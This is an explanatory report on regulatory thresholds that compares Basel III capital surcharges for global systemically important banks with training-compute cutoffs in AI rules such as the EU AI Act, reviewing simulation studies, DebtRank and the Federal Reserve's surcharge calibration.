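# Setting Thresholds That Bind: Bank Capital Surcharges and Compute Cutoffs in AI Rules

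## What a regulatory threshold sets, and when it binds

A regulatory threshold is a rule that places extra duties on a firm once a measured quantity passes a stated value. Such thresholds are common in law. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, and the European Union scrutinizes online platforms more closely once they reach 45 million monthly users there. Both examples appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) that California's governor requested.

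After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, wrote a set of rules called Basel III. One rule applies to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which are so large and interconnected that the failure of one could damage the world's financial system. It requires a G-SIB to have more shareholders' money behind it than an ordinary bank, and the extra amount is called its capital surcharge.

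Similar AI rules are newer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, traces the first to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU adopted another in its AI Act in June 2024. Both identified AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A bank or AI rule of this kind can cover the right firms without changing what they do.

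### Equity, leverage and contagion

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called equity or capital. Equity is a source of funding rather than cash set aside, and nobody can demand it back, so losses reduce it before they affect depositors or lenders. If a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of equity, its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20, and a 5% fall in the value of its assets wipes out its equity. With $10 billion of equity, the bank would survive the same loss.

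Some assets are riskier than others, so regulators multiply the value of each by a weight before adding them up. A company loan might count in full and a safe government bond at zero. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Capital requirements are percentages of this total, so a bank can comply either by raising more equity or by lending less, which shrinks the total.

Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause others, a process called contagion. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it write off their loans. If the loss exceeds a lender's equity, the lender fails as well, and its own creditors take losses. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2016), in *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk*, describe such links as one source of systemic risk, the risk that the financial system, or a large part of it, stops working because failures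 spread. They also point to herd behaviour, as when many banks sell the same assets into a falling market. A surcharge makes the failure of a very connected bank less likely, but it does not directly change the network of loans around that bank.

### Measure, cutoff and requirement

Writing a threshold rule means choosing a measure (the quantity that determines which firms the rule covers), a cutoff (the value at which the rule starts to apply) and a requirement (what a covered firm must do or hold).

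For the surcharge the measure is a score of systemic importance. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the American version of the surcharge, sets out the calculation. It uses twelve indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. For each indicator the bank divides its own amount by a global total, multiplies the result by the indicator's weight, and adds everything up:

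score = 10,000 × sum of [weight × (bank's amount ÷ global total)]

The factor of 10,000 converts the result to basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with a score of 130 therefore accounts, on a weighted average, for 1.3% of the global totals. Any bank that scores 130 or above is a G-SIB.

A bank that scores from 130 to 229 points needs extra equity worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point, up to 2.5%, and the next band jumps to 3.5%. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the list of G-SIBs every year and sorts them into these bands, which it calls buckets. The FSB (2025) reported that Bank of America had moved to a higher bucket and Deutsche Bank to a lower one. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), gives the November 2026 count as 16 banks in the lowest bucket, seven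 in the second, five in the third, only JPMorgan Chase in the fourth, and none in the fifth. Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, reported that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1%.

The measure in an AI compute rule is easier to state. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Like the distance a car has travelled, it is a quantity rather than a speed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The count excludes inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer each request. There is less agreement on what else to include. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover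 only the final run of pre-training, in which the model learns from its main body of data. The AI Act also counts the generation of artificial training data and later work that improves the model.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its cutoff of 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Here the term means large-scale harm from the most capable models, not contagion between banks.

| Setting | G-SIB capital surcharge | Compute rule in the EU AI Act |
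|---|---|---|
| Measure | Systemic importance score, in basis points | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Cutoff | 130 | 10^25 |
| Requirement | Extra equity, from 1% of risk-weighted assets upwards | Duties such as evaluating the model, reporting on it and monitoring incidents |
| If the cutoff rises | Fewer banks need a surcharge (looser) | Fewer models fall under the rule (looser) |
| If the requirement rises | Each G-SIB needs more equity (stricter) | Each covered developer has more to do (stricter) |

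Both measures stand in for something harder to observe. Lawmakers regulating AI worry about what a model can do and how much harm could follow, and they could choose a measure closer to those concerns. Bommasani and colleagues list four families of measures: properties of the developer, such as its headcount; the resources used to make the model; the model's performance in tests; and its impact, such as the number of users. A capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in tests at which extra safeguards apply, falls in the performance family. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while it can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A duty about handling training data is of little use if it first applies after training ends. This timing is a large part of compute's appeal. The George Washington article favours compute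 cutoffs, but recommends them only as a first filter that triggers a closer look.

### Why "higher" can mean stricter or looser

The last two rows of the table agree for banks and AI, but the two are easy to confuse because people usually quote the requirement for banks, a surcharge of 1% or 2%, and the cutoff for AI, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Raising the surcharge makes the bank rule stricter, while raising the compute cutoff makes the AI rule looser. Someone who reads that surcharges must be "set high enough to bind" and applies the phrase to compute will therefore end up exempting more models. To bind, an AI rule needs a strong enough requirement and a low enough cutoff.

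Banking rules, like AI rules, impose duties above a cutoff. Banks below the G-SIB level must still report data if they are large enough. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that raising the reporting cutoff to €350 billion would cut the number of these additional reporting banks by 60%.

A threshold rule sets both a cutoff and the duties that apply above it, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. If the EU lowered its cutoff to 10^24 FLOP, more developers would owe the same duties, but those already covered would owe nothing new. Stricter duties would still not apply to a dangerous model below the cutoff.

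The surcharge's settings are slightly harder to separate, because its schedule has a cutoff at every step. A bank with a score of 240 owes 1.5%, but it would owe 1% if the second step began at 250, even with the percentages unchanged. Changing the measure can also change what a bank owes. American G-SIBs calculate a second score with a different formula and owe whichever surcharge is larger. This is how six of them came to face higher surcharges at home than under Basel's rules, as Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed recalculating that second score. It estimated that surcharges would fall by 0.4 percentage points on average, or $23 billion in total, with no change to the 130-point cutoff. The change was still pending on December 1, 2026, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal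 and GSIB Surcharge Framework* described the central bank as preparing its final version.

### When a rule binds

A rule binds when it makes a covered firm act differently from how the firm would have acted without it. The comparison is with a world that nobody can observe, and a glance at what the firm did last year is a poor substitute. (Bank regulators also use the word more narrowly. When the Federal Reserve writes that the second formula is "binding" for all eight American G-SIBs, it means that this formula gives the larger surcharge. Whether the banks would hold that much equity anyway is a separate matter.)

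When a bank holds more capital than required, whether a surcharge binds depends on why the bank holds the extra. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $40 billion of equity, or 8%. Basel III's basic minimum of 4.5% and a surcharge of 1% require $27.5 billion, leaving other buffers aside. If the bank's lenders insist on 8% whatever the regulator does, the surcharge does not bind. But its managers may want to stay 2.5 points above the requirement, because an American G-SIB that dips into its surcharge faces limits on payouts to shareholders and on bonuses. In that case the bank would drop to 7% without the surcharge, so the rule accounts for $5 billion of its equity. The balance sheet is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to observe what happens when the requirement changes, ideally for some banks and not for others.

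It can also be hard to tell whether a law binds a developer that already publishes what the law requires. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure rules to be cheap partly because companies already produce much of the information for internal use. A law can still bind those companies by making them publish it. If a developer was already publishing the full document and would have continued anyway, the law does not bind, at least for now. The same law might bind later if competitors publish less and the developer then loses interest in openness. The developer may also have started publishing because it expected the law, in which case the law's effect should be measured against what would have happened if nobody had expected one. A before-and-after study would miss that effect.

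A firm that changes its plans to stay just under a cutoff is avoiding the rule, not bound by it. For example, a developer might trim a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 so that the rule does not cover its model. Avoidance can serve the regulator's purpose. A bank that permanently sells a trading business, and so drops from 135 points to 125, has become somewhat less dangerous, whereas one that only reduces its derivatives for the last week of December has not. American banks calculate several of the indicators from their year-end position, and the Federal Reserve cites research showing that derivatives totals tend to dip then. It proposes to use averages over the year instead, and estimates that this change alone would raise scores on the Basel-style formula by 2 to 3%, which suggests that the dip is modest on average but large enough to matter for a bank near a boundary.

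The trimmed AI model is more like the December bank. With 10% less compute, it is probably almost as capable as the model its developer first planned. On a list of models, it also looks the same as one whose developer never planned to use more compute. An unusual cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that some developers were avoiding it, but wouldn't show which ones.

### What "no measurable effect" can mean

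In this report, a symbolic rule is one that is in force but has no detectable effect on the outcome it was written to change. A rule binds if it changes what firms do, so it can be both binding and symbolic. For example, a surcharge may make banks hold more equity while crises stay as frequent and as bad as before. If lawmakers wrote a reporting rule so that the government would know who is training large models, the rule succeeds when the government knows, even if the number of accidents stays the same.

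When a study finds "no measurable effect", the true effect may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the study to detect. When the outcome is a rare disaster, a study can miss even a large effect. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a banking crisis in any year and a rule cuts it to 1%, which would be a great success. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real effect), a researcher would need about 2,300 country-years of records with the rule and as many without it. Fifty countries could supply each half in 46 years, but only if crises struck them independently, and contagion rules that out. This is one reason economists use simulations, which they can run as often as they like.

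An effect can also be detectable but too small to matter, depending on what is at stake and what the rule costs. If a crisis destroys $10 trillion, cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1.99% is worth $1 billion a year, which justifies keeping a cheap rule but not an expensive one. In their simulation, Poledna and colleagues found that the Basel III surcharge "slightly reduces the losses (almost not visible)", which is a small effect, not an absent one. If a study could not have detected an effect big enough to justify the rule, it leaves open whether the rule is merely symbolic.

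Legal scholars usually mean something harsher by "symbolic". American sociologists and political scientists began contrasting the practical and symbolic sides of law in the 1960s, and the label has mostly been an insult since, as van Klink, van Beers and Poort (2016) acknowledge in *Symbolic legislation theory and developments in biolaw*. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Poort and van Klink describe the common meaning as a law that does not work and that serves political or social goals other than the official ones. Some writers make deception part of the definition, while others doubt that symbolic laws always involve it. In the 1990s, Dutch theorists gave the term a more positive meaning, treating symbolic laws as an alternative to top-down commands.

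It is better to judge thresholds without considering legislators' motives. Those motives are often mixed, and even sincere legislators can pick a number that does nothing, while a cynical legislature can pass a rule that works. A rule can also start or stop working without any change in legislators' intentions, because the firms it covers have changed.

The natural way to fix a symbolic rule is to make it stricter, but a regulator can overshoot by making a requirement so strict, or a cutoff so low, that the added cost exceeds the added benefit. Suppose a 1% surcharge costs the economy $2 billion a year in lost lending and prevents $5 billion of damage, while a 2% surcharge costs $6 billion and prevents $7 billion. The 2% rule is still better than no rule, but the second percentage point adds $4 billion in costs and only $2 billion in benefits, so the regulator has overshot. Benefits also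 don't always rise steadily as a rule gets stricter. Poledna and colleagues concluded that surcharges must exceed the Basel III level to have a measurable impact, and that these larger surcharges can make the financial system less efficient. A regulator who raises a surcharge in small steps could therefore impose the costs of several increases before seeing any benefit.

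## The simulation of Basel III surcharges and what it found

To test the capital surcharge, Poledna and colleagues simulated an economy under different banking rules and compared the damage that followed when a bank failed. At every step, each bank receives a Basel score and a surcharge based on it, so the results depend partly on how the score works.

### From a bank's score to its surcharge

The global totals in the score formula cover only a sample of large banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) defines the sample as the world's 75 largest banks, any others that were G-SIBs the year before, and any that national supervisors add.

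A bank with 5% of the sample total for every indicator would score 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 points on each one, and 500 overall. Its loans and other exposures would come to about €5.6 trillion, based on the end-2024 totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A score of 500 would put it in the same band as JPMorgan Chase, with a surcharge of 2.5%. Poledna and colleagues also tested doubling and tripling every surcharge, which would raise this bank's to 5% or 7.5%.

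| Score | Surcharge in Basel III | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 330–429 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 7% | 10.5% |

The surcharge is added to a 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank. A bank with 500 points therefore needs equity worth 7% of its risk-weighted assets with the surcharge at its specified level, 9.5% with it doubled and 12% with it tripled. All loans in the simulation have a risk weight of 100%, so such a bank with $100 billion of loans needs $7 billion, $9.5 billion or $12 billion of equity.

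The simulated score uses fewer categories than the real one. The artificial economy has a single country and no derivatives, so Poledna and colleagues set the weights for cross-border activity and complexity to zero. They kept size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how hard a bank would be to replace), which they measured using a bank's total loans, its loans to other banks, its debts to other banks, and its payments. Changes in complexity largely explain why real banks changed buckets in 2025, according to the FSB, and complexity again had the most influence on scores in 2026, as the Chinese outlet 第一财经 reported. Because the simulation omits complexity, it cannot show a bank shedding complex assets to escape a higher surcharge, which is one of the responses the Basel Committee hoped for.

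### How the simulated economy works

The model is agent-based, meaning that the computer tracks many separate households, firms and banks that each follow simple rules. Two of the three researchers had worked with an earlier version. Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, used it to test a tax on interbank loans. Their economy had 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households, and they ran each version of it 10,000 times over 500 time steps. In each step:

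1. Every firm estimates the demand for its product, sets a price and works out how many workers it needs. If it cannot cover their wages, it asks five randomly chosen banks for a loan and takes the cheapest offer.
2. A bank without enough cash for the loan tries to borrow from other banks, again at the cheapest rate on offer. If it cannot raise the full amount, it does not make the loan.
3. Firms hire workers and pay them a fixed wage. Households spend 80% of the money in their accounts, and each buys from the cheaper of two firms picked at random.
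4. Firms and banks pay 20% of their profits to their owners. A firm that has run out of cash goes bankrupt.
5. Firms and banks repay 5% of what they owe. A bank that needs cash and cannot find any fails.

A crisis usually begins with a bankrupt firm, whose unpaid loans may wipe out a bank's equity. Contagion then spreads through interbank loans, and a failed bank's lenders always lose the full amount they lent it. The simulation run ends when the cascade of failures stops.

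In the model, a bank must meet its capital requirement before it makes a new loan. Banks cannot sell new shares, so a bank that is short of equity can only wait for profits to build up or let its lending shrink as customers repay. Real banks can sell shares, so the simulation probably overstates how much a stricter requirement reduces lending.

Poledna and colleagues also assume that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. They defend this as reasonable for short-term lending, but interbank loans in their model last as long as loans to firms. If lenders recovered half their money, each failure would cause them half the loss, and the same amount of equity would stop more cascades.

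Poledna and colleagues track three main outcomes: the number of banks that fail in a cascade, the total interbank debt that the failed banks leave unpaid, and the volume of new interbank loans, which they treat as a measure of the financial system's efficiency. The first two are measured from a bank that has already failed, so the simulation tests whether surcharges contain a crisis once it has begun. The Basel Committee designed the surcharge to make that initial failure less likely, and left the task of limiting the damage to other reforms, such as plans for winding up a failed bank. If a surcharge halved the number of initial failures and changed nothing about what followed, neither measure would show the improvement.

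### How DebtRank measures a bank's impact

Poledna and colleagues use DebtRank to compare how dangerous individual banks are. The index, which Stefano Battiston and co-authors introduced in 2012, estimates the fraction of a lending network's value that one bank's failure would put at risk.

The calculation starts with pairs of banks. Suppose bank A fails while it owes $3 billion to bank B, which has $6 billion of equity. B loses half its equity, so A's impact on B is 0.5. The maximum is 1, which means that B is wiped out. (The formula printed in the preprint divides by the failed bank's equity, but the explanation around it only makes sense with the lender's.)

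B's distress then spreads to its own creditors. Suppose B owes $4 billion to bank C, which has $10 billion of equity, so that B's impact on C is 0.4. Since B's distress is 0.5, C's distress is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Each bank passes its distress on once and then drops out of the calculation. Without this rule, the same loss would be counted repeatedly whenever debts form a loop.

The last step weights each bank's distress by its share of all interbank lending. If B made 30% of the loans by value and C made 40%, then

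DebtRank of A = (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.23

A's failure would put 23% of the network's value at risk, not counting A's own share. B and C survive in this example, so counting only failed banks would leave out the harm to them.

Poledna and Thurner used anonymized central bank data from early 2006 to calculate DebtRank for the 20 largest Austrian banks. The ranking from most to least dangerous looked much like the one their model produced without any tax. This is some evidence that the model realistically represents how much harm banks could do to one another, but it doesn't show how banks respond when their capital requirements rise.

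### Basel II, Basel III and a tax on added risk

Poledna and colleagues first compared three sets of rules: the older Basel II standard, Basel III with surcharges at the specified level, and a tax on interbank loans that add to systemic risk. Under Basel II, a few crises were far larger than the rest, with cascades that reached as many as 20 banks. Basel III reduced losses and the DebtRank of individual banks only slightly, and cascades still reached 20 banks. The tax removed almost all the large losses. The volume of interbank lending was about the same in all three cases.

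The comparison between Basel II and Basel III changes both the minimum capital requirement and the surcharge. Banks need equity worth 2% of their risk-weighted assets under Basel II, and 4.5% plus any surcharge under Basel III. A run at 4.5% with no surcharge would have separated the two changes, but Poledna and colleagues do not report one. This flaw makes the result more surprising, because interbank lending did not fall even though the higher minimum alone cut the permitted amount by more than half. When every loan has a weight of 100%, a bank can lend up to 50 times its equity under a 2% requirement and about 22 times under a 4.5% requirement.

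The most likely explanation is that capital requirements at these levels rarely bind in the simulated economy. A bank also needs cash before it can lend. If cash usually runs out first, or if past profits have left most banks with spare equity, banks will behave the same way under both standards. The banks' capital ratios would show whether this is right, but Poledna and colleagues do not report them. If it is, the weak effect reflects how much equity the simulated banks held, and a smaller surcharge would be enough to constrain banks with less spare equity.

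The tax works in a different way. Its formula begins with the loss that the whole system should expect:

expected systemic loss = total value × sum over all banks of (chance of failure × DebtRank)

Before a bank borrows, the central bank calculates how much the new loan would increase this figure and charges the borrower a fraction of the increase. A loan that adds no risk is not taxed. Suppose the network is worth $100 billion, the borrower has a 1% chance of failing, and a $1 billion loan would raise its DebtRank from 0.10 to 0.12 and change nothing else. The expected loss rises by $100 billion × 0.01 × 0.02, or $20 million. At the 2% rate that Poledna and Thurner used for their main results, the tax is $400,000.

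The tax is effective because it depends on who the lender is. Suppose a bank can borrow $1 billion at the same interest rate from either of two others, one that owes large sums to further banks and one that owes almost nothing. If the borrower fails, the indebted lender may drag down its own creditors, whereas the damage largely stops at the lender without debts. The tax on the second loan is therefore lower, and the borrower chooses it. The loan is the same size but is no longer part of a long chain. Over many such choices, banks whose failure would hurt others stop lending, and fewer banks supply the same total amount of credit. Poledna and Thurner found in the Austrian data that loans of equal size could differ by a factor of a thousand in the risk they added, and a rule based only on each bank's totals misses most of that variation.

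The tax had two advantages in this comparison. Its designers could choose the rate, and they could calculate it with perfect knowledge of every interbank debt. Poledna and Thurner point out that a regulator can set the rate to keep lending volume the same. When they charged the full expected loss instead of 2% of it, average losses halved again, but lending also fell by about half. A real central bank would have to record loans as they happen and quote a tax on each one. Other countries would also have to join in, since banks could otherwise move their borrowing abroad.

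The claim that the tax leaves lending unchanged also needs qualifying, because it refers only to the volume of transactions. Poledna and Thurner also report the amount that banks owe one another after mutual debts cancel out, which averaged 38.4 in the model's units without a tax and 25.4 with the tax at 2%. A flat tax of 0.2% on every interbank loan cut the volume of transactions sharply but left this figure at 32.4. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from smaller net debts as well as from a better arrangement of them. But the flat tax barely reduced large losses, so smaller debts cannot be the whole explanation.

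### Doubling and tripling the surcharge

Surcharges had a clearer effect when Poledna and colleagues doubled and tripled them. Average losses and the DebtRank of individual banks fell, but interbank lending also fell "by roughly the same factor". In a hypothetical case where lending fell by a third, average losses would also fall by about a third, leaving average losses per dollar lent about the same. Poledna and colleagues present the actual results as curves on a graph and give no percentages. The loss curves kept a similar shape at all three surcharge levels, and large crises became smaller only because banks lent less to each other.

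Poledna and Thurner had earlier tested flat taxes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% on all interbank loans, and there too losses fell by roughly as much as lending did. The surcharge is supposed to target dangerous banks, but its results in the simulation looked much like those of a flat tax, which applies to every loan regardless of risk.

Cutting losses and interbank lending by the same percentage may still be worthwhile if crises are damaging enough and firms can find money elsewhere. The simulation does not put the benefit of smaller losses and the harm of reduced lending on a common scale. It does show that the surcharge was an inefficient way to reduce losses in this economy, since the tax reduced them more with a smaller fall in lending.

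Larger surcharges also led to larger waves of bankruptcy among firms. Suppose a bank with a score of 500 has $100 billion of loans and $12 billion of equity, and a firm defaults on $1 billion. The bank now has $99 billion of loans and $11 billion of equity. At the specified surcharge, it needs equity equal to only 7% of its loans, or $6.9 billion, and can go on lending. At the tripled surcharge, it needs 12%. Its remaining equity supports less than $92 billion of loans, so it has to cut lending by more than $7 billion. Other firms then lose access to credit, some of them go bankrupt, and their banks take further losses. Economists call such a rule pro-cyclical because it deepens a downturn that has already begun.

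The journal version of the study gives this result less prominence. The preprint warned of "pro-cyclical side effects" in both its title and its abstract. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2017), *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs are far less effective*, omits the warning from both. Its title compares surcharges unfavourably with the tax and no longer states that they "fail to control systemic risk". The claim about the size of the surcharge, however, became stronger. To have a measurable impact, surcharges had to be "larger" than in Basel III according to the preprint's abstract, and "substantially larger" according to the journal's. *Restructuring financial networks to reduce systemic risk*, a summary from IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Poledna and Thurner worked, says that they must be "much higher" and describes the loss of efficiency as "severe". None of the three texts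 quantifies these terms. The preprint's main comparison covers only one, two and three times the Basel level, so it cannot locate the point at which the effect becomes measurable.

### Changing what the score counts

The remaining experiment varied the measure used to set the requirement, not its size. A bank can be dangerous because it owes a lot to other banks, which would lose money if it failed, and it can be vulnerable to their failure because it has lent them a lot. Poledna and colleagues compared surcharges based on the usual Basel weights, surcharges based only on a bank's debts to other banks, and surcharges based only on its loans to them.

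For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the surcharges until interbank lending was about the same in each case. The resulting surcharges were 2.75 times the Basel level with the usual weights, 3 times with debts alone, and 4.5 times with loans alone. Surcharges based on debts made the largest crises less common but did not eliminate them. Surcharges based on loans left the largest crises as common as before and made medium-sized losses more likely.

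With lending held steady, the choice of measure alone changed how bad the worst crises were, which suggests that more safety does not always require a matching cut in lending. A regulator who doubles a surcharge that seems too weak may be solving the wrong problem if the surcharge falls on banks that are exposed to trouble rather than those that spread it. Better targeting did involve a trade-off, because spreading systemic impact more evenly across banks made their vulnerability to one another less even, and vice versa.

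Poledna and colleagues conclude that Basel's score mostly measures the risk a bank faces, because its indicators are "predominantly based on assets". That describes their simulation better than the actual rule. If the four indicators they kept retain their original proportions, assets account for two-thirds of the simulated score. In the actual rule's twelve indicators, assets such as loans and securities make up about 50% of the weight and liabilities about 23%. The rest goes to activities such as processing payments and looking after clients' securities. The real score may therefore identify dangerous banks somewhat better than the simulated one did.

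In 2013 the Basel Committee considered a measure closer to what Poledna and colleagues wanted, which would have used mathematical models to estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk. It decided against this because such models were at an early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. Regulators could still act on this experiment without a model by raising the weight the score gives to debts to other financial institutions. These debts are already one of the score's indicators, with a weight of 6.67%, and the Committee already collects the data.

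### How many banks the cutoff left out

A surcharge for the most important banks is meant to exempt most banks. Whether it did so in the simulation depends on how many banks there were and how Poledna and colleagues handled the missing indicators. They report neither, but there were almost certainly 20 banks, since they extended a 20-bank model and observed cascades of up to 20 banks.

Scores are shares of a total, so the average score is higher when there are fewer banks. If Poledna and colleagues scaled up the weights of the four remaining indicators to add up to 100%, the 20 banks shared 10,000 points, an average of 500 each. The bank with a 5% share in the earlier example would be typical in this economy. If they left the four weights unchanged, the weights added up to only 40%, and the banks shared 4,000 points, an average of 200 each.

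| | Weights scaled up to 100% | Original weights, adding up to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 500 | 200 |
| The 130-point cutoff as a share of the average | 26% | 65% |
| Combined share of the system if ten banks fall below the cutoff | Less than 13% | Less than 32.5% |
| Share of the largest bank if 19 fall below the cutoff | More than 75% | More than 38% |
| Surcharge for an average bank at one, two and three times the Basel level | 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% | 1%, 2%, 3% |

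If the banks were all the same size, the cutoff would have left out none of them under either assumption. It could have left out as many as 19, but only if one bank dominated the system. The evidence on how unequal the banks were is mixed. Poledna and Thurner found that, without a tax, the lending network in their version looked like one in which banks pick partners at random, which is evidence against a dominant bank. But some of their banks had a much higher DebtRank than others. The surcharge probably applied to most of the banks and missed a few of the smallest.

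The real cutoff is far more selective than the simulation's. The Basel Committee's sample has at least 75 banks, so the average score within it is at most 133 points, almost exactly the cutoff. Only 29 banks are on the current list, and thousands of smaller banks are not in the sample. When a surcharge restrains a real G-SIB, some of its customers can borrow from banks that face no surcharge. The simulation had few such banks, or none, so a higher surcharge worked much like a higher capital requirement for every bank. That would help explain why lending and losses fell so closely together.

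The table's last row also affects what "three times the Basel level" meant. For an average simulated bank, it was a surcharge of either 7.5% or 3%, depending on a choice that Poledna and colleagues did not report. Basel III already prescribes 3.5% for its top band, which is more than the lower figure but less than half the higher one. A regulator cannot convert the simulation's multiples into a percentage for real banks without knowing which figure was used.

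## How large a bank surcharge must be: other estimates

Poledna and colleagues simulated the effects of Basel's surcharges. A regulator can instead decide how safe a G-SIB should be and then calculate the surcharge that would make it that safe. Economists who have done this have reached widely different answers, mostly because they choose different targets and expect different losses.

### Deriving a surcharge from a target

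The method behind the American surcharges appears in the Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), a white paper on what regulators call the expected-impact framework. The Basel Committee's surcharges rest on the same idea. The starting point is the loss that society should expect from a bank:

expected loss = chance of failure × damage if it fails

If a G-SIB and an ordinary bank follow the same capital rules, they are about equally likely to fail, but the G-SIB's failure would do more damage. The Federal Reserve aims to make the expected losses from the two banks equal. It picks a large bank that is not a G-SIB as a reference, then raises the G-SIB's capital requirement until its lower chance of failure offsets the greater damage.

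Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing in any year and its failure would do $100 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A G-SIB's failure would do four times the damage, or $400 billion, so its chance of failure must fall to 0.25% for its expected loss to be the same. If each extra percentage point of capital halves the chance of failure, the first point lowers it to 0.5% and the second to 0.25%, so the surcharge is 2%.

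To replace the invented numbers, the Federal Reserve had to estimate how quickly extra capital makes failure less likely. It collected the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banking groups from 1987 to 2014, expressed them as a share of risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of results. On that curve, a large bank has a 1% chance of losing at least 4.4% of its risk-weighted assets in a year and a 0.5% chance of losing at least 5.9%. A bank that can absorb a loss of 5.9% is therefore half as likely to fail as one that can absorb 4.4%, which means that halving the chance of failure takes about 1.5 points of capital, not one. The general formula is:

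surcharge = 2.18 × ln(G-SIB's damage ÷ reference bank's damage)

Here 2.18 is the slope of the fitted curve, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a surcharge of 3.0% for a G-SIB that would do four times the damage.

Nobody can directly measure the damage a bank's failure would do, so the Federal Reserve used the systemic importance score and assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage. It placed the reference bank at the cutoff of 130 points. JPMorgan Chase then had a score of 473, 3.6 times the reference bank's, and the formula gives it a surcharge of 2.8%, compared with 2.5% under Basel's schedule. On these assumptions, Basel's surcharge is close to the right level.

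### How the assumptions change the answer

The choice of reference bank matters more than anything else in the formula. The Federal Reserve considered four candidates and called them all plausible. For each, it calculated a range of surcharges to allow for statistical uncertainty about the slope of the curve.

| Reference bank | Its score | JPMorgan Chase (473) | Bank of America (311) | State Street (146) |
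|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank exactly at the cutoff | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 1.7–2.1% | 0.2–0.3% |
| The highest-scoring American bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 3.4–4.4% | 2.0–2.6% |
| A bank with $250 billion of assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 4.9–6.4% | 3.5–4.5% |
| A bank with $50 billion of assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 8.8–11.4% | 7.4–9.6% |

No American bank scored between 51 and 146, so any cutoff in that gap would have identified the same eight G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve chose a number near the top of the gap, partly to match the international standard. If it had set the reference bank's score at 51, the formula would have added two percentage points to every G-SIB's surcharge, almost as much as JPMorgan Chase's whole surcharge under Basel.

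The Federal Reserve chose the bottom of the corresponding gap for its second formula, which it proposed in March 2026 to recalculate. That formula replaces the category for how hard a bank is to replace with one for short-term wholesale funding, money borrowed from large investors that must soon be repaid. JPMorgan Chase scored 857, against 100 for a reference bank, and its calculated surcharge was 4.1–5.3%. The American schedule sets the surcharge for a score of 857 at 4.5%, nearly double the 2.5% that Basel requires. The largest American bank has thus had a surcharge close to the doubled one that Poledna and colleagues simulated.

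The assumption that damage rises in proportion to the score is also questionable. The Federal Reserve thought damage probably rises faster, because a bank that must quickly sell a very large portfolio drives prices down further than one selling a small portfolio. If damage rose with the square of the score, the formula would double every surcharge.

The loss records make bank failure look less likely than it is, because government rescues in 2007 and 2008 prevented some losses and failed banks dropped out of the data before their final losses appeared. But rules that took effect after the crisis should make very large losses rarer, which biases the records in the other direction. The Federal Reserve assumed that the effects of the rescues and the new rules roughly cancel out, but admitted that it could not measure either.

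Banks have used the same formula to argue for lower surcharges. Large banks must now issue long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which lobbies for the biggest American banks, assumes that this debt cuts a G-SIB's chance of failure by 30% and the resulting loss by 10%. The bank's expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of what it was. In the Federal Reserve's formula, a reduction of that size is equivalent to almost exactly one percentage point of capital. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumed 30% and 10%.

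The Federal Reserve considered two other ways of setting the surcharge. The first was to raise it until the cost of another percentage point equals the benefit. A 2010 Basel Committee study had put the best capital level for banks in general at 13% of risk-weighted assets, which the Federal Reserve said could justify a G-SIB surcharge of up to 6%. The second was to offset the advantage a G-SIB gets when lenders charge it less interest because they expect a government rescue. The Federal Reserve judged that it could not estimate either method's inputs precisely enough to set surcharges for individual banks, and it described all the available methods as highly sensitive to their assumptions.

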